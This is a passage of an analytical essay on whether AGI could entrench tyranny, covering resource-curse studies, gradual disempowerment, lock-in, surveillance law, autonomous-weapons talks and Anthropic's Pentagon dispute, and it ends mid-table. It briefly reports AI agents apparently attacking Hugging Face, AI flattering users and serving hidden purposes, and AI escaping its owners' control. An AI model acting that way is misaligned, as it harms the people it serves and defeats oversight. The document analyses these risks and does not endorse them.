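In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. Until 1918, no country produced $100 worth of oil per person a year, and in 1949 only four did. For decades afterwards, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments took control of that money during the 1970s, many by nationalising the companies' property.

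The political difference appears only after this change. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so more than twice as often as those with it. When Andersen and Ross defined oil producers as countries that produced at least $500 worth of oil per person, the other countries became democracies five times as often as the producers.

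Haber and Menaldo had also pointed out that most of 53 resource-dependent countries became more democratic over time. Andersen and Ross replied that countries without such resources had moved much further toward democracy, so oil could have held the resource-dependent ones back. Their reply is convincing because a trend among oil states alone cannot show what would have happened without oil.

The evidence therefore gives good support to one part of the analogy, which is that a dictatorship is more likely to survive when its government gets its money from a resource instead of from its people. The timing also suggests that it matters who receives the money. If AI companies avoided tax on most of their profits, their owners would gain the independence that oil gave to governments. Countries without large AI companies might lose their income tax revenue without replacing it. Their governments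 would then be too poor to look after people, whatever their incentives.

But these studies mainly measure whether dictatorships become democracies, so they provide much less evidence about whether established democracies would collapse. Drago and Laine themselves cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with relatively high levels of democracy did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies, though the democracies in the study still needed their people's work when the oil money arrived.

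### Why some oil states look after their people

Oil's effect on public services is less clear than its effect on dictatorships. Eibl and Hertog (2023) explain in *From Rents to Welfare* that most studies have found that resource wealth is associated with worse health and education. But many of those studies compared oil states with other countries of the same average income. Oil can give a country the same average income as one with a long history of good schools, so the oil state looks bad in the comparison even if oil has improved its schools. A few studies that avoid this problem find that resource wealth improves health and education on average.

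Countries also vary widely around this average. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, but their governments used the money very differently.

| Country | Politics when the oil money came | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | A stable democracy with little corruption | Saved much of the money in a fund worth over $300,000 per person |
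| Oman | A monarchy facing a revolt | Built schools and clinics; child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 |
| Equatorial Guinea | A dictatorship with no mass movement against it | Left most people very poor; child deaths fell from 263 to 109 per 1,000 births over the same years |

Sultan Said, the first ruler of Oman to receive oil revenue, spent almost none of it on his people's welfare. In 1968 he allocated 75% of the budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He thought schooling would create rebels, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." By then, a revolt in the south had grown into a Marxist movement seeking to take over the whole country, and its supporters complained that they remained poor while oil revenue grew.

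In July 1970 the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British support. Qaboos believed development would prevent a revolution. The number of pupils rose from 750 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. He also spent more on the army, which he could afford because oil revenue was rising fast. His forces had defeated the rebels by 1976.

Eibl and Hertog tested whether this pattern held elsewhere. They identified countries where a mass movement seriously threatened the government, and estimated what would have happened without the threat by combining data from similar countries that did not face one. In oil states, the share of young people in secondary school was 15 percentage points higher than this estimate in the 15 years after the threat began. They found no consistent improvement where the rebels only wanted to secede, or where the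 government had no oil money. The result also seems to depend on left-wing movements, perhaps because these demand better public services.

This also explains Equatorial Guinea. In 2004 foreign mercenaries plotted to overthrow its president, Teodoro Obiang. Such a plot gives a ruler good reason to pay his guards well but no reason to build clinics, and Obiang has faced no mass movement that better clinics might weaken.

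The example of oil states is not reassuring for people without votes. Oil rulers became generous because they were afraid, and Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and drones to remove that fear. Xu found that welfare spending grew more slowly in Chinese counties with early surveillance systems, which is consistent with that expectation. Drago and Laine also argue that a regime that had bought off its people could always return to repression.

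That last argument fits the evidence less well. Oman's left-wing movements had almost disappeared by the late 1970s, but the government kept providing generous services for decades. Eibl and Hertog think welfare tends to last because cutting it would give people a reason to unite against the government. Rulers in the Gulf still seemed to fear this in 2011, when Saudi Arabia responded to revolts in other Arab countries by announcing about $130 billion of extra spending. Existing public services may therefore survive for some time after AGI, but a ruler who no longer feared protest would not have this reason to keep them.

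Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, conclude that giving people a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, but a small share can trigger it. If so, a ruler who could still lose to a revolt would do better to share generously than to offer token payments.

The Gulf states also provide evidence against a simple version of the intelligence curse. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up almost nine tenths of the population and do most of the work. The governments depend on these workers but give them few rights and can send them home. Citizens do much less of the work but receive far more support. Being useful is evidently not enough to make a state care for someone, and it is not always necessary. Citizenship and the ruler's need for loyal supporters can matter more.

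Norway is the most hopeful example, because its people have benefited from oil without having to frighten their government. The economist Steinar Holden, who has advised the finance ministry, doubts that other countries can easily copy it. Norway already had a stable democracy, a capable civil service and a critical press when it found oil. Many rich democracies also have these advantages. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a large unearned income well, but its government has never stopped needing its workers, because about 70% of state revenue still comes from sources other than oil, including taxes on its people's work.

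### People whom states already support without needing their work

Modern states already spend a great deal on people who will never work again. OECD countries spend an average of about 8% of GDP on public pensions. Many governments also pay for 90-year-olds' hip replacements, which they would have little reason to do if they were interested only in their workers' output. If Drago and Laine's two reasons are the only ones that matter, pensioners must have some influence over those in power.

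According to the US Census Bureau, 76% of American citizens aged 65 to 74 voted in 2020, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24. When Ronald Reagan's government proposed cutting pensions for people who retired early in 1981, the Senate voted 96 to 0 against the plan. Pensioners also have working children, and younger voters support pensions partly because they expect to need one.

AGI would put most adults in the position of pensioners. In a democracy they would still have votes, but fewer of them than of today's pensioners would have working relatives who could strike on their behalf. The treatment of pensioners is therefore better evidence about what would happen in a democracy than in a dictatorship. China pays pensions without holding competitive national elections, but retired urban employees receive more than 3,000 yuan a month on average, while most old people in the countryside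 receive around 200. Part of the gap exists because urban workers and their employers paid much more into the system, but the people with the least economic and political influence still receive by far the least.

If states act only from self-interest, it is harder to explain why democracies pay for the care of people with severe learning disabilities, often at great expense. Many of these people never work or vote, and there are too few of them to threaten anyone. Their relatives can vote, but many voters with no disabled relatives also support this care because they think it is right, and they could continue to think so after paid work ends.

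Governments have not always protected disabled people. Nazi officials described those who could not work as "useless eaters", and German school textbooks included arithmetic problems about the cost of keeping them alive. Between January 1940 and August 1941, the regime murdered about 70,000 patients in gas chambers. Hitler stopped the gassings after relatives and clergy protested, but doctors and nurses continued to kill patients with drugs and starvation. Historians estimate that about 250,000 people died in all.

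The regime needed the patients' families to work and fight, which may explain why it responded to the protests at all. It then kept killing in ways that were easier to hide. This history supports both sides of the argument about AGI. People who are not needed can be in great danger under a government that sees them only as a cost, and the protection they get from others who are needed is real but unreliable. The kind of government also matters a great deal, since Britain and the United States had disabled citizens who could not work and did not set out to murder them.

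### Whether the people in charge would lose power too

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, agrees that states could lose their incentive to serve citizens whose work has no value. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, he disputes the larger claim that nearly everyone, including the rich and the rulers, would lose power.

Davidson's economic argument is that income has to go to somebody. If people stop earning wages and AI systems are not paid, all the income goes to the machines' owners, who are human. These owners could have an AI invest their money as well as any other AI could. Even if AI systems did earn wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, or governments could tax them heavily. Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people own much capital, so his argument implies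 extreme inequality among people, with some humans still holding economic power.

He makes a similar argument about the state. The leaders of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies would have excellent advice from AI, which, if truthful, would warn them that they were about to lose control. They are few enough to reach an agreement, and he doubts that they would keep competing until they had all lost. He thinks everyone could lose power even if AI does what people want, but guesses that this is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

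Jan Kulveit replied that the formal owner of something may not control it. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from officials who collected customs for medieval kings. The king once had a large say in these taxes and could spend the money, but now the money is his in name only. In Kulveit's view, the head of a large institution often serves it more than he or she controls it. An AI system that faithfully served the American government as an institution might leave no individual with much power, whereas one that served the president personally would mean the republic had become a dictatorship.

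Another participant in the discussion pointed out that British kings did not lose their power gradually and peacefully. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled in 1688 after an invasion that many of his subjects supported. On this reading, the monarchy's history is closer to a violent takeover than to gradual disempowerment. The objection fairly describes how the change began, but British monarchs have since lost a good deal of influence without bloodshed.

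Property protects people with modest savings less than Davidson suggests. Kulveit argues that the right to own shares depends on a state that enforces it. Davidson answers that this is already true today. One of Kulveit's co-authors replies that people with jobs can recover from losing their savings, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. The co-author also notes that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. That legal restriction also excludes most AI systems, so it would mainly widen the gap between rich people and everyone else, which is the outcome Davidson expects.

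The co-authors also doubt that leaders would protect human control for its own sake. One imagines a leader who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI then take over and do as it pleases. Leaders who refused might lose to rivals who accepted. Davidson considers this a failure of alignment, because the leader could instead choose a successor AI that pursued human interests. The co-author disagrees, expecting AI that is safe in this sense to perform so much worse that competitors would not use it. Much of their dispute depends on how much performance must be given up for safety, which nobody knows.

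Davidson tried to make the best case for gradual disempowerment and found it more convincing than he had expected. His *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes AI that quietly serves its own purposes as well as its users', without seeking power. Companies sell flattering systems because customers prefer them, and governments prefer advice that justifies what they already want to do. By the time anyone wants to change course, most people no longer trust the systems that would give them accurate answers. Davidson still considers this less likely than a deliberate seizure of power.

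For ordinary citizens, the disagreement matters less than it first appears, because they lose their influence whether a few people end up in charge or no one does. Davidson mainly rejects the idea that the beneficiaries of the intelligence curse would eventually become its victims too, and leaves the rest of the argument largely intact.

He is more optimistic about timing, because a gradual process would give people years to see what was happening and use AI to help them respond. Kulveit and colleagues fear that companies would meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence the laws and opinions that might restrain them. Both predictions assume that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment take uninterrupted technological progress for granted. If progress stopped while people still did a tenth of the essential work,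 they could halt the economy by refusing to do it.

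## How the risks would combine, and whether the result could last

Workers who could still halt the economy would have some protection against surveillance and machine forces as well as neglect, because a ruler who imprisoned or killed them would lose their labor. In this way, each of the three claims about AGI depends on conditions described in the others.

### What each claim needs from the others

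| Claim | What it lacks by itself | What could supply it | Harm it could do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Someone to arrest the people it identifies | Machine police | Self-censorship, wrongful arrests |
| Machine forces and new weapons | Knowledge of whom to attack, and supplies that do not depend on workers | Surveillance and an automated economy | A coup, a massacre, a man-made epidemic |
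| Displacement | A reason for rulers not to fear the people they neglect | Surveillance and machine forces | Lost jobs, lower wages, permanent inequality |

A ruler who took power in an AI-enabled coup but had automated only the army would still need civil servants and workers. Of the three risks, displacement depends most on the others, since in the earlier spending example a selfish ruler kept paying for health and education until machines had also made a revolt unlikely to succeed.

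Many of the harms could happen even if only one of the three claims were true. Police in Xinjiang detained huge numbers of people without AGI, robots or mass unemployment. A small group would not need an army to release a pathogen. If wages collapsed, people could lose their homes even if their government had never spied on them. Someone who finds one claim unconvincing therefore still has to consider the other two.

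New weapons could also strengthen Bostrom's case for watching everyone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that better surveillance could help catch people plotting a coup.

The order of events may matter as much as whether they all happen. Companies already sell language models that can read everyone's messages, but they don't yet sell robots that can police a street. If office workers lost their jobs before such robots existed, they would face human police officers, many with unemployed relatives, and would have a fair chance of winning legal protection. If the robots came first, people might have little bargaining power left by the time they lost their jobs.

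*Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on why democracies arose and spread, concludes that rising inequality and the automation of work threaten them most. It treats automated armies and cheaper repression as contributing factors. That ranking seems reasonable for established democracies, where people have political influence to lose. In a dictatorship, surveillance and force probably matter more.

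### What has ended past tyrannies

Lock-in means a political order becoming so secure that it can last indefinitely. No tyranny has achieved this. Past totalitarian regimes, which demanded complete obedience from everyone, fell because of foreign enemies, internal resistance and failed successions, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism* by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Economic failure and splits among the elite have also weakened many dictatorships.

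| Cause | Example | How AGI might remove it | What could still go wrong for the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of the ruler | Stalin's death in 1953, after which the Soviet state killed far fewer people | Longer lives, or an AI that pursues the dead ruler's aims | Disputes over who may instruct the AI |
| Elite splits | Portuguese officers' overthrow of their government in 1974 | Software replaces officers and officials | Betrayal by engineers, relatives or bodyguards |
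| Revolt | East Germany in 1989 | Surveillance finds organisers and machines obey orders to shoot | An uprising that nobody predicted |
| Foreign defeat | Vietnam's overthrow of the Khmer Rouge in 1979 | A decisive military lead, or a world government | Rivals build AGI of their own |
| Economic failure | Soviet stagnation before 1991 | Wealth that does not depend on willing workers | Bad decisions based on false information |

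Coups by insiders have been the most common of these causes. The political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, about two thirds, in coups. Popular uprisings removed 32 and foreign intervention 16. But a coup often replaces one dictator with another, so these figures measure the dangers to a ruler better than the dangers to a regime.

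AGI would therefore matter most if it freed rulers from depending on the generals and officials who usually overthrow them. But if every machine obeyed one person, a plotter who captured that person's means of giving orders would control all the machines at once, without having to persuade any troops. To prevent this, the ruler could require several people to approve important orders, but each of them would then have a veto.

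In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. He answers, in an extract on Econlib (2005), that "succession is the key to longevity". A regime needs future leaders who believe in it. But while freer countries exist, these leaders have to learn about them or let their own country fall behind, and what they learn may destroy their faith. Caplan concludes that the great dangers are any technology that solves the succession problem and any move towards world government.

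Other evidence suggests that a ruler's death seldom ends a regime. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that without ageing the average dictator would rule for only about four years longer. But Caplan is mainly concerned with how a regime changes. Communist rule outlived both Stalin and Mao, but life in the Soviet Union and China became much less dangerous after they died. An AI that enforced a dead ruler's wishes could prevent that kind of improvement.

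AGI might add less protection against foreign defeat and economic failure than the table implies, because some regimes already withstand both threats. North Korea's nuclear weapons make an invasion very dangerous, and its government survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Economic failure seems to end a regime mainly by turning the elite or the public against it, and AGI would make economic failure less likely to end a regime in this way.

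### How AI could preserve a regime

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed case for lock-in in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that AGI would make it possible to store a set of aims without error, build institutions that keep pursuing them, and defend such an institution for millions of years once it dominated the world.

Storage is the easiest part. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a file on separate computers, and each copy has a 1% chance of containing an error at a given point. If the computers follow the majority, the result is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong. The chance of that is

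3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³,

or about 0.03%. With five copies it falls to about 0.001%. The calculation assumes that errors occur independently, so the copies have to be far enough apart that one earthquake cannot damage them all.

Institutions can already preserve their rules in writing for centuries, but a constitution cannot answer questions that its drafters never considered. A stored AI could answer such questions, because its makers could spend years teaching it how they would decide difficult cases. Their successors could then consult it about new ones.

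Keeping working AI systems faithful to those aims is harder, because they have to learn about a changing world and learning might change their goals. The institution could start up an unaltered copy of the original AI to judge important decisions, or let many copies vote. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could save one perfectly loyal model and continually replace its AI workforce with fresh copies of it.

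Voting corrects random changes, but it does not help if every copy changes in the same way, as copies of one model might well do if they learn the same new facts. An extremely cautious institution could forbid its systems to consider unsettling questions, or even halt philosophy and technological progress. Forethought considers the arguments about storage and defence solid, but is less certain of the argument about faithful AI.

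The case also assumes that the institution has no serious military or economic rival, which has never been true of any dictator. A ruler with rivals could not rely forever on one saved model, because his rivals' models would improve. He would have to adopt newer systems and check the loyalty of each one, much like Caplan's problem of choosing a successor. Lock-in therefore seems much harder for a regime that rules one country than for one that rules the whole world.

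Forethought argues that lock-in would be feasible but does not claim that it is likely. A regime could first secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to develop ways of lasting for centuries. Democracies could use the same methods to protect basic rights while leaving other matters to voters. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

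### If AGI spreads widely

All this assumes that rulers have much better AI than everyone else. If AGI became cheap and widely available, citizens and private groups might use it to organise, expose official lies and defend themselves.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) examines this possibility using a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The theory holds that freedom survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are both strong enough to keep each other in check. Outside the corridor, the state is either a "despotic Leviathan" that overpowers society or an "absent Leviathan" that is too weak to govern it. Both terms borrow Thomas Hobbes's word for the state.

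AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. It could give officials new powers of surveillance and control, or make private groups so capable that people stop obeying the state or seeing it as legitimate. Bullock and colleagues trace these effects through officials' individual decisions, the structure of government agencies, and how voters influence policy. If software replaced thousands of benefits officers, for instance, a minister could change every benefits decision in the country with one instruction. If companies or armed groups offered better services than the state, people might turn to them instead.

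Wide access to AI would protect people best where defence takes few resources. Encryption, for example, lets a person with an ordinary phone send a message that a government with vast computing power cannot read. Access would help less in a physical fight, where the side with more drones has the advantage however good its opponent's AI advice is. A state or large company that owned most of the chips could also run far more copies of the same AI than ordinary people could.

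Access to AGI would also not restore workers' bargaining power. An excellent AI adviser could help them plan a better strike, but the strike would achieve nothing if their employer no longer needed them. They would have to own much of the machinery as well as have access to it. Wide access would also help small groups that want to make weapons, and a weak state would be less able to stop them. People have little freedom where the state cannot control armed groups, as in Haiti's capital, most of which gangs have controlled in recent years.

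The effects would probably differ between countries. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, an article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that the effects depend on a country's existing institutions, the strength of its civil society and how it adopts the technology. This is a good reason to doubt that AGI would turn every country into a dictatorship. But displacement might weaken institutions and civil society, so their present strength is an uncertain guide to what would happen.

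### If rulers cannot control their own AI

In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the legal theorist Scott Veitch argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. AI agents can move across borders, where the security services have less power. Prison and the other threats that such states use against people have no effect on them. They can imitate loyalty to a party or nation but do not feel it. Authoritarian governments also often justify themselves by delivering economic growth, and if that growth comes from replacing workers, it will leave many citizens out of work and angry.

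OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its own agents had probably carried out an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that July.

Veitch is most persuasive about the difficulty of controlling AI that acts independently, and less so about loyalty. An army does not need its machines to feel loyal if they reliably follow orders. Developers can test an AI in thousands of simulated emergencies, which no general can do with a human officer. They may also learn to inspect its reasoning directly. Neither method can yet guarantee obedience, so a dictator who handed an army to AGI would be taking a serious risk.

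A cautious ruler could reduce the risk of losing control of AI by using simpler systems. Reading citizens' messages and matching their faces do not require an AI that can act alone for weeks. Loss of control is therefore a greater threat to automated armies and governments than to surveillance. Some rulers might also keep human officers because they fear losing control, and those officers could still refuse orders.

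If a ruler could not control his AI, a lasting human dictatorship would be less likely, but partly because AI that does not share human aims could end up ruling instead. That might be no better for the public. Forethought points out that this could happen if developers never solve the problem of controlling AI but keep building more capable systems.

### Whether rival states would protect people

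Competition between states has often helped ordinary people. About 2.7 million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961, and the government built the Berlin Wall largely because it needed the workers it was losing. A country that treated its people badly could also fall behind in science and industry, and Caplan thinks that the visible success of freer countries demoralised communist leaders.

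AGI could remove much of this pressure. A ruler who did not need workers would lose little if they left, and other countries would have less reason to admit them. Drago and Laine argue that competition might even reward neglecting the population. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the least scrupulous countries could grow fastest and so gain influence, while more scrupulous ones could lower their standards to keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that authoritarian countries could overtake democracies by saving and reinvesting more of their output.

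How strong the pressure would be depends partly on the kind of growth that AGI brings. Suppose two economies follow the same path, but one is a single period ahead. If each grows exponentially, as e^t, the leader stays about 2.7 times as large as its rival. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what happens if growth itself accelerates, with the economy growing as e^(t²). The ratio between the two is then

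e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1),

which is about 2.7 at the start, 20 after one period and 148 after two. A rival that far behind could not punish the leader for anything. Growth could not accelerate forever, though, and the rival could try to copy or steal the leader's technology.

A country far ahead of all others would also risk less by spending money on its people. Closely matched rivals would face the most pressure to neglect their people, though they could in principle agree to limit that pressure. AI might help them do so if each side could verify that the other's automated forces would comply with the agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that states might make such commitments last indefinitely and later regret them.

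A world government would end this competition, but it would also remove the foreign armies and free societies that have helped to bring down tyrannies. It could arise if one country became stronger than all the others combined, or if the major powers agreed to it to control dangerous technology. Caplan fears the second route, and warns on Econlib (2008) that uniting against threats to humanity could be more dangerous than the threats themselves. His warning applies more to an agreement to form a common army than to a treaty that lets countries inspect each other's data centres, because under the treaty each country would keep its own army.

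### Multiplying the premises

A lasting tyranny requires several things to happen, and it is easy to misjudge the probability of them all happening together. One version has five premises:

1. Someone builds AGI that can do most work more cheaply than people.
2. A small group keeps control of it, so that it neither spreads widely nor escapes them.
3. Machines replace enough workers, officials and soldiers for the group to rule without the public's cooperation.
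4. The group uses this freedom to oppress or neglect the public.
5. Nobody manages to remove or reform the regime for several generations.

The percentages that follow are illustrations, not estimates. If each premise has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.5^5, or about 3%. But they are unlikely to be independent. A group that alone controls AGI, for example, has both the means and a motive to replace soldiers who might turn against it. The correct method is to give each premise the probability it would have if all the earlier ones were true:

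P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 if 1) × P(3 if 1 and 2) × P(4 if 1 to 3) × P(5 if 1 to 4).

With values of 50%, 70%, 80%, 80% and 80%, the result is about 18%, nearly six times as high. Dependence between the premises can also lower the result. AGI capable enough to replace an army might be especially likely to escape its owners' control, so the second premise could be less likely if the first is true.

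The result depends heavily on the last premise. On the same numbers, the first four premises have a 22% chance of all being true, which is the chance of a tyranny of any length. *Stable totalitarianism*, another version of the 80,000 Hours article, gives a guess of 5% for the chance that a dictator would succeed if he tried to entrench his rule indefinitely and the technology made it possible. Using 5% instead of 80% for the last premise would lower the result from 18% to about 1%.

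80,000 Hours puts the overall risk of stable totalitarianism at below 1% over roughly the next century. Caplan gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about 0.5% per century. The two figures are close, but this is weak confirmation, because both are guesses and 80,000 Hours knew of Caplan's. Caplan also wrote that if his chapter made readers afraid for their own future, they were taking him too seriously.

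Dividing a story into more steps can make it seem less likely than it is. Ten independent premises at 80% each give a combined probability of only 11%, but people may forget that some premises nearly guarantee others. A single chain also leaves out other ways to reach a similar result. If the small group lost control of its AI, the second premise would be false, but the public could still lose its influence through gradual disempowerment. If that had a 10% chance, it would add to the original chain's 18% for a combined risk of 28%, because the group cannot both keep and lose control.

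## Limits set by law, contract and ownership

Rules adopted early enough could make several of these premises less likely to hold. A parliament could ban mass surveillance, AI companies could refuse to sell certain services, engineers could build machines that reject illegal orders, and the public could own part of the AI industry. People who find the three claims too gloomy often point out that such measures are possible. But these limits are useful only if somebody can enforce them, and enforcement is hardest when a government wants to remove them.

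### Data that US agencies can buy

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, which usually means the police need a judge's warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court applied this to phone location records. It ruled that the police should have had a warrant when they obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's records from phone companies. The records contained 12,898 location points.

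That ruling covers records the government forces a company to hand over. Government lawyers have argued that buying the same kind of information is different, because anyone can buy it. A 1986 privacy law restricts what phone and internet companies may give the government, but it does not cover data brokers, the firms that trade in personal information. A weather app can therefore sell its users' locations to a broker, which can sell them to a federal agency. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought such data and had searched Americans' locations without a warrant five times in two and a half years.

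Five searches are very few, but the agency set that limit in its own rules and could change it. Amodei (2026) argues in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that AI makes the gap much more serious. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations. Each record may reveal little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of each person's life, across the whole population.

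Courts have no federal ban to enforce when agencies buy data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 in April 2024 to ban such purchases, but the Senate never voted on the bill. Montana banned them in 2025, but only for its own state agencies.

Even a clear ban would depend on someone discovering violations. From 2006, a secret court approved the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it, and Congress ended the programme. The public legal challenge succeeded only because of Edward Snowden's disclosures. An intelligence service run mostly by AI would have fewer people who could leak such information.

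### Europe's ban on live face recognition

The European Union's AI Act has a more direct prohibition. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, which mainly means matching people's faces against a database as they walk past a camera. The police may still use it to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A country must pass its own law to use these exceptions, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency the police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. The rules for searching recorded footage are looser.

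The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. An intelligence service could therefore run a system that the Act would forbid the police to use. A system that is also used to search for ordinary criminals loses the exemption. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in cases about phone and internet data that a government cannot escape EU law merely by citing national security. But the government first decides what counts as national security, and a legal challenge can take years.

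Hungary has already tested the protection the AI Act gives. In March 2025 its parliament allowed bans on Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify participants. Legal experts said this broke the Act, though that partly depended on whether the police matched faces quickly enough to count as "real-time". In June at least 100,000 people marched through Budapest anyway, and the police later announced that they would not fine them. The size of the crowd probably protected the marchers more than the Act did. National authorities enforce most of the Act, and each country decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined.

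### The talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty specifically restricts autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which bans blinding lasers and restricts incendiary bombs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the 128 countries that have ratified the convention decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

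In 2023 these countries asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be legally binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes how the Netherlands, which chaired the group, produced and revised a draft. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 supported using it.

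The convention's members hold a review conference only every five years, so campaigners saw the one in November 2026 as an important opportunity. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations.

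The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker agreement. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts have two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding measures. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement because a binding treaty remains possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a negotiating mandate. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on any that directly target people.

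In October, 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations, A News reports. Countries that want a treaty could negotiate it in a forum that does not require consensus, as governments did for the 1997 landmine ban, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland did join, then gave notice in 2025 that they would leave because they feared Russia. Inspectors would find compliance with an autonomous weapons treaty harder to check than compliance with a landmine ban, since a software change can remove the need for a human operator.

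These talks may not protect protesters, because the CCW covers armed conflict and its text excludes riots and other "internal disturbances". Unless a new protocol set a wider scope, it would not apply to a government that sent armed robots against a crowd in its own capital. Human rights law would still apply, and the government's own courts would have to enforce it.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

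A contract can forbid what the law allows, as Anthropic's contract terms did until the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

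On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon or its contractors. He also threatened to obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

Amodei refused on 26 February and gave different reasons for the two limits. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and wrote that some of it is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly practical. He accepted that they might be critical to national defence, but thought current AI was too unreliable to control them and that proper safeguards did not yet exist. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his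 offer to work together on improving reliability.

The Pentagon's main argument was that the government should decide how to use the military, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon rather than to a technology company. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, adds that commanders face uncertainty if the supplier of an essential system keeps control over the system's lawful uses.

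This argument should be taken seriously because nobody elected Anthropic, and a company that can block surveillance could also block an operation that the public supports. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to particular military operations and that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. The Pentagon disputed this account and told the courts that Anthropic had once said a possible operation would violate its terms.

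On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. The Pentagon then excluded Anthropic under two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge the two exclusions in different courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

| | Judge Rita Lin, California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
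|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
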